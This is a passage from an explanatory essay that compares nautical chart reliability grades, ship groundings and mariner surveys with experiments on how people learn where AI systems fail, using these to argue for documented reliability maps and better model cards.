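The crew had other ways to find the error. More detailed coastal charts differed from the general chart, and the crew could also have checked the reef's position against the official list of lighthouses. The Navy's investigators mainly blamed the failure to reconcile these sources. As the ship approached, people on the bridge reported flashes from a lighthouse, but the crew kept trusting the electronic chart and GPS. GPS gave the ship's position accurately but could not show that the chart had the reef in the wrong place. According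 to Military Times' *Report minesweeper's loss was preventable* (2013), the ship ran aground almost exactly where its general track crossed the reef's south islet. The crew had also planned a route through a restricted area around the reef, and staying out of that area would have prevented the accident.

In U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation Results Released* (2013), the fleet's commander, Admiral Cecil Haney, blamed a "lack of leadership" for the crew's disregard of electronic warnings and what they could see. The Navy removed four officers from their posts. It is less clear whether any alarm sounded, because the fleet's statement refers to alarms that the crew disregarded, while Nextgov reports that those on watch described none.

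Chart errors this large are rare. After the accident, the agency reviewed digital charts covering more than 116 million square miles of ocean and found only one other significant error, a stretch of the Chilean coast that was about 7 km out of place. That error also came from satellite imagery. A navigator who trusts the chart will therefore nearly always be right about a reef's position, which makes it hard to keep the habit of checking.

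### The charts' errors compared with their grades

| Ship | Grade | Error the grade allows | Error on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pazifik | C | 500 m in position | About 400 m |
| Stellar Banner | B | About 1.4 m in depth | At least 2.6 m |
| Indian Partnership | C | About 5 m in depth | About 42 m |
| USS Guardian | None | – | About 15 km in position |

The Stellar Banner's figure comes from a depth of 17.4 metres that Brazil's hydrographic office added to the chart near the ship's track a year after the accident. The chart had previously shown more than 20 metres there. The investigators do not know the source of the correction, and nobody surveyed the spot after the accident, so the figure is less certain than it looks.

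Only the rock that the Pazifik struck was within the error limits of its grade. The other two grades were not necessarily wrong, because the permitted errors apply only to charted depths, and both grades mean that surveyors did not search the whole bottom. For the Indian Partnership, the incomplete search was the only warning in the grade, and the allowance in metres was falsely reassuring.

The same difficulty would arise on a reliability map. Suppose a system fails on 2% of the contracts that testers happened to try. The testers may have missed an unusual type of contract on which the system nearly always fails, but a user might still take 2% as the risk for every contract in the region.

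### Limits of accident reports

To judge how dangerous it is to ignore a grade, we need to know how many ships ignored it and arrived safely. Accident reports rarely give that number, but the Stellar Banner report comes close. The investigators used the position signals that ships broadcast to count 1,167 outbound passages by bulk carriers from the bay in 2019. In 280 of them (about one in four), the ship left the channel near the same buoy as the Stellar Banner and followed a similar route. The investigators concluded that this was relatively common practice. The count makes the master's decision look less unusual, but it doesn't show that the route was safe for his ship, because only 12 of the 280 passages were by ships in its size class. Even if such a ship had a one in five chance of grounding on each passage, 12 passages in a row would all be safe about 7% of the time.

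AI developers could count uses more easily, because their systems can log every request. Outcomes would be harder to track, because a user may never notice that a contract summary left out a clause, whereas a ship's crew usually knows when it has hit a rock.

Hindsight is also a problem, because once investigators know where the rock is, the dashed line on the paper chart and the warning in the sailing directions seem obvious. Before the grounding, they were two details among hundreds, many of them about dangers the ship would never meet. In *StayAway areas*, Moggert-Kägeler and Salaudeen describe how the chart company ChartWorld uses satellite data to detect underwater shoals, and they re-examine the sites of the Pazifik grounding and another accident. Finding a shoal where a ship has already struck one is encouraging, but a fair test would also include places with no known accident and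 count how often the method raises a false alarm.

Investigators can also mistake an ordinary habit for a cause. *ECDIS application and usability*, a study by Denmark's marine accident investigators (DMAIB), notes that accident reports often mention unsuitable safety settings and disabled alarms. It also found that users routinely respond passively to ECDIS alerts because there are so many and they seem irrelevant. If nine in ten ships that ran aground had an alarm switched off, this would suggest a cause only if the share were lower among other ships. The study adds that users rely on the data more because it is generally accurate, and that they lose sight of where it came from.

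The causes named in a report depend partly on who wrote it. When a crew trusted a poorly surveyed chart, the BSU faulted the equipment. In a case involving a similar chart, the MAIB drew attention to the planning. The US Navy, investigating its own ship, concentrated on leadership and discipline. These were different accidents and the conclusions may all be sound, but a tally of causes across the reports would partly reflect the investigators' habits. Outsiders also cannot always check the conclusions. Robles (2013), in *USS Guardian probe report evades key issues raises more question*, complained that the Navy's report did not include true copies of essential navigational documents.

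These four cases were chosen because they went wrong in different ways, so they do not show which kind of failure is most common. Other groundings share some of the same elements. When the container ship Kea Trader hit a reef off New Caledonia in 2017, the officer of the watch had not noticed that the chart was graded D, and nobody had enabled the ECDIS route check, according to Maritime Cyprus's summary of the official report. Investigators mostly examine serious accidents, not cases where ships touched bottom lightly or missed a rock by luck. Accident reports also leave out crews that saw a D and took another route, so they cannot show how many groundings the grades have prevented.

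## What surveys of mariners and AI users show

Surveys and interviews can reach the crews that accident reports leave out, including those who have never run aground. In 2011 the IHO asked its member states to pass mariners a questionnaire about the quality marks on paper and electronic charts. More than 600 professional and leisure mariners replied, and the analysts had time to analyse 574 of the replies. Of these respondents, 421 had more than ten years of navigation experience.

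### Grades on paper and on the screen

Some paper charts have a diagram of confidence zones in the corner, called a zone diagram, in place of the older source diagram. The IHO asked mariners whether they used either diagram, and asked ENC users whether they used the CATZOC display.

| Quality information | People who answered | Said they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source diagram (paper) | 405 | 296 (73%) |
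| Zone diagram (paper) | 109 | 82 (75%) |
| CATZOC display (ENC) | 193 | 44 (23%) |

The other 149 ENC users, or 77%, did not use the display, and the share was about the same among new and experienced navigators. Since the zone diagram and the display both show zones of confidence, the IHO concluded that mariners disliked the digital presentation, not the grades. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, as sampling error is about 6 percentage points for the display and 8 for the zone diagram.

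The two groups answered slightly different questions, though. The IHO asked mariners about a diagram only if they had first said that their charts carried one. This excluded anyone who had never noticed the diagram, which raised the share of users among those who remained. ENC users seem to have gone straight to the question about the display. This difference alone could explain the gap only if about 59 of the 193 ENC users knew that the display existed, because 44 is 75% of 59. That is possible, but it would mean that most ENC users had never noticed the display, which would also be a failure.

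Mariners used the source diagram about as much as the zone diagram, even though the source diagram lists survey details and leaves the judgment to the reader. This is mildly encouraging for designers of reliability maps, because it suggests that people will look at either test details or a summary grade if it is in plain view. When asked about replacements for CATZOC, respondents tended to favour a colour overlay they could call up on demand. They would have to remember to switch it on, as with the existing display.

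These figures probably overstate how much mariners used the grades. People who volunteer to answer questions about chart quality probably care about it more than most mariners, and "use" could mean anything from a glance to a full calculation of clearance. The figures are also old, so the 77% is not a reliable description of crews today. In 2011 most large ships did not yet have to carry an ECDIS. In addition, only about a third of the respondents answered the question about the display.

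### Why people pass over the grades

The IHO asked mariners who ignored the paper diagrams to choose from a list of reasons. The most common choice was that they had sailed the same route many times before. Some wrote in their own reasons, most often "I trust that the charts are correct". Others deferred to pilots' local knowledge, or relied on experience and instruments.

The IHO ranks the written reasons but doesn't say how many people gave each. At most 136 people could have answered, so the top reason may come from only a few of them. The IHO reports no reasons for the 149 ENC users who left the display alone, the group that matters most now that ships navigate by ENC.

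Having sailed the route before is a fair reason if the ship, its draught and the seabed are all unchanged. The crew of the Indian Partnership had also sailed their route before, but at half the draught. Trust in the chart is a worse reason, because the diagram is meant to show how far mariners should trust the chart.

Later interviews help explain where the trust comes from. MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) was the joint project behind the Danish findings on alerts. Between February and July 2018, investigators interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed crews on 31 ships of various types during voyages in European waters.

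According to DMAIB, checking the ship's position by other means seldom revealed a discrepancy, so some officers considered the checks counterproductive. Only officers who had encountered gaps or errors in the chart data, or had lost satellite positioning without warning, fully understood why the checks mattered. Officers also knew little about the surveys behind their charts. Many were sceptical of functions they did not understand, such as the alerts, but had unfounded confidence in the information on the screen. If AI users behave the same way, they will pay less attention to a system's documented weak areas as the system improves, because they will encounter fewer failures to remind them to check.

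Crews who know a chart's grade may still trust the chart too much. The investigators' list of groundings includes the Nova Cura, which hit a wrongly charted reef in Greek waters in 2016. The ship's master and navigator assessed the area as U, though it is unclear whether they did so before the accident. According to the list, the modernity of the ECDIS also obscured how unreliable the underlying charts were.

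Training might correct some of this. In the 2011 survey, 183 mariners (66% of those who answered) felt they had received too little training on data quality, and 216 (78%) wanted more. The percentages imply that only about 277 of the 574 answered. If everyone who skipped the question was content with their training, the share who felt undertrained would fall to about a third.

*From Paper to Digital*, a later paper that draws on a questionnaire of 154 active seafarers, also reports concern about insufficient training. In the 2018 interviews, some officers said the standard ECDIS course, which typically lasts 40 hours, focused too much on operating the equipment in a simulator and too little on its limitations. The few users with expert knowledge had mostly received extensive training at their own companies, which mainly ran cruise ships or tankers.

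### Claimed and actual understanding

The IHO also tested mariners' knowledge by showing them marks from paper charts, asking whether they understood each one, and asking those who said yes to explain it.

| Mark on the chart | Said they understood | Of those, explained correctly | Implied share of all asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dredged to…" note | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Potentially dangerous wreck | 98% | 76% | 74% |
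| Broken depth contour | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Dotted danger line | 76% | 44% | 33% |
| Note on discontinuity between surveys | 53% | 55% | 29% |
| Depth in an upright font | 44% | 36% | 16% |

(The last column multiplies the two before it, so it assumes that everyone who claimed to understand a mark tried to explain it.)

Respondents did best on the dredging note, which is written in words. They did worst on the upright font, which marks a depth as unreliable or as copied from a less detailed chart. Many thought this font meant that the depth was in different units. The Stellar Banner's paper chart used a broken contour to warn of the shoal near the ship's track. If the bridge team was typical of these respondents, each officer had roughly a 40% chance of being able to explain that symbol.

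The marking was strict, and the IHO concedes that it was subjective. The abbreviation "Rep'd (1999)" means that someone reported a danger in 1999 but nobody has confirmed it. The markers failed anyone who left out "but not confirmed", and only 36% of those who tried to explain the abbreviation passed. A navigator who forgot that the report was unconfirmed might still avoid the spot, which is what matters for safety. The form was also flawed, because a single yes-or-no question covered this abbreviation and four others.

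The results were different for ENCs, where survey details are in fields with six-letter codes. Depending on the code, 21% to 43% of respondents said they understood it, and most of them were right. SUREND, for example, gives the date a survey ended. Only 21% said they knew this code, but 94% of them explained it correctly, so about one respondent in five could have read a survey date from that field on the rare charts that gave one. The IHO sensibly concluded that future charts should use plainer names.

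To find out whether users understand a reliability map, a developer should therefore ask them to explain a grade. Asking mariners whether they understood would have been fairly accurate for the dredging note but very misleading for the dotted danger line.

### Alarms and manuals on working ships

If nobody looks at the grades, the software could check them and sound a warning, which the Pazifik's ECDIS did not do. But observations on board by the British and Danish investigators suggest that warnings cause other problems.

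Besides ignoring the frequent alerts, crews found ways to stop them, especially in pilotage waters near ports. Some never set the values that trigger an alarm, and others muted the sound. Where the software did not allow muting, some physically disabled the sounder. Planners who used the automatic route check had a similar problem. They said they could easily miss a critical alert among many minor ones, and some ignored or bypassed the check and inspected the route by eye.

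DMAIB lists 15 groundings from 2008 to 2017 in which the set-up or use of the ECDIS played a part. In five, someone had disabled, muted or switched off the audible alarm, and in two more the alarm was not working. The interviews, which give some idea of what happens on ships that arrive safely, show that officers also silence alarms during ordinary work, so a muted alarm found after an accident is weak evidence that the crew was unusually careless.

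Interviews explain a habit better than they measure how common it is. For a figure, the investigators quote a 2019 survey by the marine insurer Shipowners, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Among third officers, the most junior rank in the breakdown, 60% agreed. Agreeing meant that respondents thought this happened, not necessarily that they did it themselves.

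An AI product that showed a warning for every input from an untested region could have the same problem. If most of a firm's contracts fell into such regions, its staff would soon start clicking past the warning. It would be more useful if it appeared only where testers had found frequent failures, or where a mistake would be expensive.

Written documentation did no better than alarms. Many officers turned to the ECDIS manual only as a last resort, and some complained that it was too long. One officer on a cruise ship could not remember ever taking it out. Another, on a ferry, had searched the manual for "guard zone" and found nothing, because the manual called the function "lookahead". Users could have the same trouble with model cards that describe input regions in terms they would not think to look up.

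When officers got stuck, they usually asked the colleague responsible for planning the voyage, who would consult the manual for them. Counting only the people who read the manual would therefore understate its influence on how the crew used the equipment. The planner could also misunderstand something and pass the mistake on, a risk that such a count would not show.

### An insurer's assessment

More recent figures come from NorthStandard, a marine insurer. In February 2024 it launched a free online assessment of ECDIS knowledge for its members' crews. According to NorthStandard's *FAQs ETA*, the assessment has 48 multiple-choice questions in 16 subsections, one of which covers CATZOC and the accuracy of ENCs. The subsections average three questions each, so the assessment can give only a rough idea of what an officer knows about confidence zones.

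NorthStandard's *ETA Report Offers First Ever Industry Benchmark of ECDIS Knowledge* (2026) gives results from more than 5,000 assessments taken by the crews of almost 120 NorthStandard members. Two-thirds of bridge teams could not identify chart updates, and nearly half did not prioritize the correct chart scale when planning.

The findings on confidence zones are vaguer. Infomarine's summary of the results, *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, states that "many respondents" misunderstood CATZOC and other signs of survey reliability. The UK Hydrographic Office (2026) reports that users do not consistently interpret the accuracy indicators when making decisions. Neither gives a percentage, and a percentage would not be comparable with the IHO's 77% because the IHO asked whether mariners used the grades, while NorthStandard tested whether they understood them. An officer may understand the grades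 without using them.

The 5,000 assessments may also come from fewer than 5,000 people, because NorthStandard encourages companies to repeat the exercise. Officers take it online and have up to four hours, so some may look up answers they would not know on the bridge. Others may rush, since the results are anonymous and their employer sees only the fleet's overall score. Looking up answers would raise scores and rushing would lower them, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

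NorthStandard also reports that scores rise on a second attempt. The April announcement put the improvement at "up to 10%", but a later NorthStandard article, reposted by Sea and Job, called 10% the average. The improvement could come partly from having seen similar questions before.

The insurer has good reason to look for dangerous gaps in its members' knowledge, but its announcement also promotes its own product. The UK Hydrographic Office helped write the questions, and the assessment's recommended reading includes the Office's publications. The general finding is still believable, because the accident investigators, who had no product to promote, had already seen much the same thing on board in 2018.

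### People who read AI documentation

For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people and asked them to think aloud as they looked at various versions of standard and interactive model cards. The interactive cards let readers explore the documentation and try out the model. Some participants were experts in machine learning, language processing or AI ethics, and others were analysts who used such models at work without being experts. The researchers argued that existing documentation mainly suited experts. They concluded that careful design, interactivity and the choice of wording, visual cues and warnings helped the analysts find their way through the cards.

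These participants read a card because a researcher gave it to them. Their comments are useful to someone designing a card, but they don't show how many people would open one unprompted or change their plans after reading it. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied how cards are written. They found a substantial gap between published cards and the original proposal for model cards, and built a tool that nudges data scientists to write better cards.

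This is weak evidence that people would read a reliability map. Neither study has a figure comparable to the IHO's, and both are several years old. Many people now use an AI system through a chat window or an office program and may never see its card.

The marine surveys are only a rough guide to how office workers would behave when using AI. Navigators are trained professionals who must plan each voyage, and most of the ENC users among them still ignored the grades. Office workers usually have less training in the tool and no duty to read about it, which suggests that even fewer would look at reliability grades. But they can often test an AI system on a few harmless examples before relying on it, while a ship's crew can't safely test a chart's accuracy near a reef.

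A developer could find out fairly cheaply whether customers know and act on the limits described in an AI system's card. Web logs would show how often people open the card, but in many firms one person probably reads the documentation for everyone else, as the voyage planner does on a ship. It would be more informative to interview the people who approved the system for a task such as reviewing contracts, including those who have never seen the card. The interviewer could ask which kinds of contract the developer had not tested, check the answer against the card, and then ask whether the firm was using the system on those contracts anyway.

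## What experiments on displaying and describing reliability show

The surveys do not show whether a better symbol or a clearer warning would change what people do. Hydrographic researchers have tested new symbols for confidence zones, mostly to see whether people can read them. Computer scientists have told some users where an AI system fails and compared their decisions with those of users who were not told.

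### Why the stars had to go

An ECDIS shows CATZOC grades as clusters of stars repeated across each zone. An A1 cluster has six stars, the number falls by one with each grade to two for D, and unassessed areas carry a U. Kastrisios, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Techniques for Depth Quality Information on Navigational Charts*, point out that this creates the most clutter where the data are best. The stars obscure the depths most in well-surveyed water and less in areas where mariners should trust the chart less.

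A 2020 IHO presentation lists other faults. The clusters are not intuitive, may not fit inside a small zone, and dominate the screen, including in dusk mode, the darker setting for low light. The scale also stops at two stars, so a mariner who sees a D zone on its own might think there is a worse grade. Hydro International's *Improving Uncertainty Visualization in ENCs* cites a study by Samuel Harper and colleagues that found mariners have trouble understanding the stars and rarely use them. This fits the 2011 survey, in which most ENC users ignored the display. The IHO's data quality working group decided that the pattern "should not be used in S-101", the new chart standard.

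A replacement was hard to find because charts already use most of the obvious visual signals. Most strong colours have another meaning on an ECDIS or don't work in one of its lighting modes. Lighter and darker shades change the look of the chart underneath. Readers learn little from a symbol's size when there is no other size on screen to compare it with.

In *Proposals for Visualizing Uncertainty of Bathymetric Data in S-101 ENCs*, Gladisch and Ruth (2016) also ruled out red, amber and green, which the IHO's working group wanted to keep for under-keel clearance. They proposed a grid over the chart that fades as the data improve, so that a clear view means good data. The working group found this unintuitive and cluttered. Gladisch and Ruth used the same grid for unassessed areas as for the worst grade, reasoning that both mean much the same to a mariner. Hydrographic offices already blur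 this distinction when they give unsurveyed water a D.

### Five designs compared

The University of New Hampshire has a mapping centre that took on the problem. In UNH Center for Coastal and Ocean Mapping's *Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display*, the researchers set five requirements for a new symbol. It should:

- interfere as little as possible with the rest of the chart;
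- correspond unambiguously to one grade;
- draw attention to the areas with the worst data;
- be easy to remember without a key;
- work in every lighting mode.

The researchers developed two designs to meet these requirements and drew three others for comparison. Two of those three were based on ideas that had circulated within the IHO.

| Design | Sign of worse data | Mariners' and chart makers' opinion | Students' performance |
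|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | More lines in the pattern | Ranked first | Behind dot clusters |
| Dot clusters | More dots in each cluster | Ranked second | Fastest, fewest errors |
| Opaque colours | Warmer colours | Ranked third | Behind dot clusters |
| Transparent colour | A change in transparency and saturation | Poor overall, but good at drawing attention to bad data | Slowest, very many errors |
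| Colour with texture | Both colour and pattern | Failed on most questions | Better than its ratings |

With the lines and the dots, readers find the grade by counting. One line or dot means grade 1, two mean grade 2, and so on, so the worst data get the densest pattern. Unassessed areas have a separate pattern. In the 2020 version, the lines also showed some information that is lost in a composite grade. Double lines meant that surveyors had not covered the whole seafloor, and dashed lines meant that nobody had quantified the error.

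The opinions come from an online survey that the centre ran with three US maritime academies. Of the 94 people who replied, 86 had worked at sea, 51 of them for more than ten years. They rated each design on sample charts and then ranked all five. Lines and dot clusters together received 70.9% of first-place rankings in day mode and 60.5% in dusk mode, compared with the 40% expected if nobody had a preference. Kastrisios and Ware (2022), in *Textures for Coding Bathymetric Data Quality Sectors on Electronic Navigational Chart Displays*, treat this preference as the main result. But respondents fell broadly into two groups, one preferring patterns and the other colours.

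In a laboratory test with 26 students, Ware and Kastrisios (2022), in *Evaluating Countable Texture Elements to Represent Bathymetric Uncertainty*, measured how quickly and accurately people could read each design. For every trial, the computer drew a new imitation chart with a crosshair at a random point, and the student entered the grade there. Students responded fastest to dot clusters, both with a key on the screen and when working from memory.

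Preference therefore predicted performance fairly well but not perfectly. The survey respondents liked lines best, while the students did better with dots. Some of this difference may be because the students had not formed habits from years of looking at charts.

One survey question had a correct answer. It asked respondents to name the grade on a piece of chart that showed only one. Kastrisios and Ware report that the colour designs produced considerably more errors here than in the laboratory, and that the countable patterns produced fewer errors than the colours in both settings. A reader can judge a shade of orange only against the yellow or red beside it, but can count three dots without comparing them to anything. This matters in practice because a crew that has zoomed in on a narrow passage may well see only one zone.

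People who look up one input region of an AI system will be in the same position. An "amber" rating makes sense only to someone who knows the rest of the scale, but "failed 12 of 40 tests" makes sense on its own.

Neither study included the old stars, so neither can show how much better the new designs are. The researchers were also comparing their own designs with alternatives they had drawn themselves. The poor result for transparent colour is still believable, because participants using it were slow and inaccurate in a test with right and wrong answers.

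### From reading a grade to choosing a route

The participants in these studies did not have to plan a voyage. A student who entered "4" had read the symbol correctly, but a navigator must also work out what grade 4, the old C, means for the route and for every sounding along it. Even that may not be enough, as on the Stellar Banner, where the second officer allowed for the grade when calculating the clearance in the channel, but the master then left the channel.

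In JHC/CCOM's *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation*, the same New Hampshire researchers acknowledge that this reasoning is a burden even when the grades are clear. They have built two displays that do it for the navigator. One draws a band along the planned route, wider where the position error is larger, and circles any depth that could be too shallow for the ship. The other draws a warning area around each charted hazard, sized by the position error. The area around the rock that the Pazifik struck would have extended 500 metres from it, so a route passing 400 metres away would have crossed the area.

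For comparison, the researchers imitated an ordinary ECDIS route check with a fixed search distance of 275 metres. This check would have missed the Pazifik's rock. In well-surveyed water, it would also raise alarms about rocks whose positions are known to within 20 metres.

Gladisch and Ruth had proposed something similar, a colour for water that might be too shallow, which navigators could use without knowing the zone's grade. Suppose a ship needs 15 metres of water and the chart shows 17. In an A1 zone the depth error is at most about 0.7 metres, so the water counts as safe. In a C zone the error can reach 2.85 metres, which could leave only 14.15 metres, so the ECDIS would colour the area as potentially unsafe.

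A display like this can make matters worse if it accounts for only part of the danger. The water where the Indian Partnership hit an uncharted shoal would have appeared safe on it, because an allowance for depth error does not account for gaps in the survey.

It is still unclear whether such displays change the routes navigators choose. JHC/CCOM was designing an experiment for professional mariners but had no results yet. By the end of September 2023, its line and dot patterns were in an alternate catalogue of symbols for the new charts, so that a laboratory could test them in simulators and at sea.

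The UK Hydrographic Office (2026) came closer to measuring decisions by putting working crews from tanker, gas and bulk fleets in bridge simulators in Athens. With the old charts, 5 of 20 planned waypoints counted as safe, compared with all 20 when the crews had S-100 data and could adjust their timing. The new data included water levels and currents, so crews could tell when a shallow passage would be deep enough.

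The trial suggests that navigators readily change their plans when the display calculates the consequences for their own ship. However, it did not test quality grades, and the navigators treated more water as safe, not less. That is an improvement only if the 15 extra waypoints were safe. The participants also stressed the danger of relying too much on automated calculations.

### How people guess where an AI system fails

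Decisions are easier to study with AI systems, because accepting or rejecting an answer takes seconds and the computer records it. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far behind the current ones. Their error rates are therefore out of date, though their findings about people may stay valid for longer.

Someone without a reliability map has to guess a system's competence from what they have already seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 such guesses across 79 kinds of task. Participants learned whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then said whether this changed their expectations for another question. The researchers used these answers to predict which questions people would give to various language models.

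When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would give it, because people who saw it succeed would also trust it on questions it could not answer. The researchers predicted these choices rather than observing them, so the result suggests that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had the model finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also wrote a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details in interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared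 with 60 to 70% of those with it.

Some of the consultants with GPT-4 were first given brief training in prompting it. They did no better on the business case than the others, and apparently somewhat worse. Learning to use the model did not help them notice that this task was beyond it. Some officers had a similar concern about ECDIS courses, which they felt taught too much about operating the system and too little about its limitations.

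The participants were professionals doing something close to their usual work, yet many did not recognise a task that they would have done better on their own. A current model would probably solve that case, but as models become more capable, their weak areas shift, and the remaining ones may be harder to recognise.

People might learn from experience where a system is unreliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how users build a picture of a system's "error boundary", the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Their experiments varied how simple the boundary was to describe, how consistently the system failed beyond it, and how many features the task had. All three affected users' picture of the system and how well the human and the AI performed together. Users worked best with systems whose errors were predictable and simple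 to define.

Whoever draws up a reliability map has to trade precision against what a user can remember and apply. A user could learn from experience that a system fails on "contracts of more than 100 pages", but not that it fails on "contracts of more than 100 pages that amend an earlier agreement, about a third of the time", even if the second description is more accurate. For the same reason, two systems with the same overall competence may differ in how safely people can use them.

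### Stating the weakness beside the case

Leaving users to learn an AI system's weak regions from experience means letting them make mistakes. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried telling users about these regions directly. The researchers hired 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A third looked for fake hotel reviews, a third labelled satellite images and a third identified birds. Within each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some saw the answers with warnings about the system's weak regions.

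The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its mistakes in advance, and progress in AI has not made the experiment obsolete. Each participant judged 30 items. The system was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two weak regions, where it was right 40% and 20% of the time. For reviews, these regions were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. A typical warning was that the model was "20% accurate for this type of instance".

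People with both the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, at 95% confidence) and on birds (by 0 to 16 points). There was no difference on satellite images, because people already got about 90% right unaided. The warnings did not improve overall accuracy over the AI by itself by a statistically significant amount on any of the three tasks. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

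The warnings made a clear difference in one region, which covered two similar species of woodpecker. People working alone could tell the two apart. Those who saw the AI's mostly wrong answers did significantly worse, but those who also saw the warning did about as well as people without the AI. The warning prompted them to use their own judgment.

With the fake reviews, participants had little else to judge by, and the warnings did not significantly improve their results in either weak region. They would have done better to reverse the AI's answers there. A review is either genuine or fake, so if a system is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak regions and accepted them on the ordinary reviews would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. The system alone got 22 right, or 73%, and the participants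 averaged less than that under every condition. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings did not make clear enough what to do.

Participants who saw warnings also seemed to rely more on the AI where there was no warning. This helped them because the system was very accurate on those items. The same reaction could do harm with a real model card, where a region without a warning may be untested.

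Practice also helped. Among people who saw warnings on the review task, accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, or roughly 18 points over the session. Someone who reads a warning once in a document doesn't get this practice.

Despite these effects, participants with and without warnings did not differ significantly in their ratings of how much they trusted the system, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. A developer who tested a reliability map by asking customers whether they trusted the product more would probably miss any change in how they used it.

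### Teaching the weak regions in advance

Another approach is to teach people about the weak regions before they start. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that searches for regions of similar inputs where people rely on an AI system when they shouldn't, or ignore it when it is right. A language model then describes each region by comparing examples inside it with examples outside. Participants learn these descriptions, along with advice to use or ignore the AI in each region.

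The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred road photographs and decided whether they contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, then a widely used language model. Some participants also saw live recommendations on whether to use the AI's answer for each item. Most groups had about 50 people.

| What participants had | Traffic lights correct | Exam questions correct |
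|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI and teaching | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI and live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI, teaching and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

(The AI systems alone scored 79.0% on traffic lights and 72.9% on the exam questions.)

Teaching raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain over the AI without extra help. People also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. The gain may not have come from the researchers' own method of finding regions, though. Another group, taught regions found by a rival method, scored 80.4%, which is 2.2 points lower, and a gap of that size between groups this small could easily be chance.

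On the exam questions, teaching made no difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations already showed when it was unsure, for instance by stating that a question lacked necessary information. GPT-3.5 also scored 20 points higher than people working alone, so overruling it would help on fewer questions.

The live recommendations were disappointing. On the exam questions, they seemed to lower accuracy by about 5 points when people saw them without the teaching, although this could be chance, and they added about 6 seconds per question. On traffic lights, people who had both teaching and recommendations used a button to accept the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for people who had teaching alone, but they were no more accurate. A warning or recommendation can therefore greatly change people's decisions without improving them, and measuring only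 how often people followed the advice would have made this look like a success.

Every participant, including those without teaching, first saw a card describing how well people and the AI performed, so the experiment is a partial test of a model card. On traffic lights, people who had only the card and the AI did no better than people without the AI. On the exam questions, people with the AI did slightly better than the AI alone, so the card may have helped, but there was no group without a card to compare them with.

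### Which features of a warning changed decisions

The main improvement in the chart experiments was in comprehension. Readers identify a grade more reliably from a pattern they can count than from a shade of colour, even when only one grade is on the screen. This matters because people cannot act on a grade they have misread. In an earlier study by Mozannar's group, participants worked through examples and then described an AI system's weak regions in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. They may simply have been the more careful participants, but the result fits the idea that comprehension is a necessary first step.

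People also needed a better option than accepting the AI's answer for a warning to improve their decisions. In the woodpecker experiment, they could identify the birds themselves, so the warning helped. The review warnings failed because people could not judge the reviews and did not think to reverse the AI's answer. A warning about long German contracts would help a German lawyer more than a manager who does not read German. A reliability map would be more useful to the manager if it included an instruction to send such contracts to a lawyer.

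The experiments gave conflicting results about timing. Cabrera and colleagues had some success with warnings beside the item, while Mozannar and colleagues did better by teaching people beforehand than by advising them on each item. This may be because the warnings in the bird task gave people a fact to weigh, whereas the live recommendations gave them an instruction to follow or resist. That is only a guess, since the tasks, systems and participants also differed. In both cases, people had a few short descriptions they could apply immediately, which is unlike reading a long document weeks before the decision.

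Newer evidence is limited. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 successor to the work of Bansal and colleagues, still reports that little prior research compares how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with a system. The older experiments also involved quick judgments about single images or questions. An AI agent that works for hours and returns a finished report gives its user far more to check, and a warning about one kind of input may no longer show which part is wrong.

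None of these experiments labeled an item as untested. Participants saw warnings about regions where the AI was known to be weak, advice on whether to use it, or nothing. We therefore do not know whether people treat "unassessed" differently from "poor" or from no label, although a reliability map depends on that difference. Researchers could find out by making one change to the design that Cabrera and colleagues used. They could mark some items as coming from an untested region, leave others unmarked, and count how often participants check the AI's answer in each case.

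## What AI documentation says, and what the rules require

In the experiments, a short description of a weak region sometimes helped people decide when to overrule an AI system. In practice, the developer has to write that description and put it where customers will find it. Model cards have had a place for it since researchers proposed the format in 2018, but most published cards contain little about which inputs a system handles badly, and even less about which inputs nobody has tested. The law requires only some of this missing information.

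### The original model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). It has nine sections, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), an early version of the study by Bhat and colleagues. The section on test results is supposed to give separate scores for each group of people or condition that might affect the system, and for combinations of these. The combinations matter because a smile detector, the subject of one of the two sample cards, could work well on men overall and on older people overall but fail on older men, who make up only part of each group.

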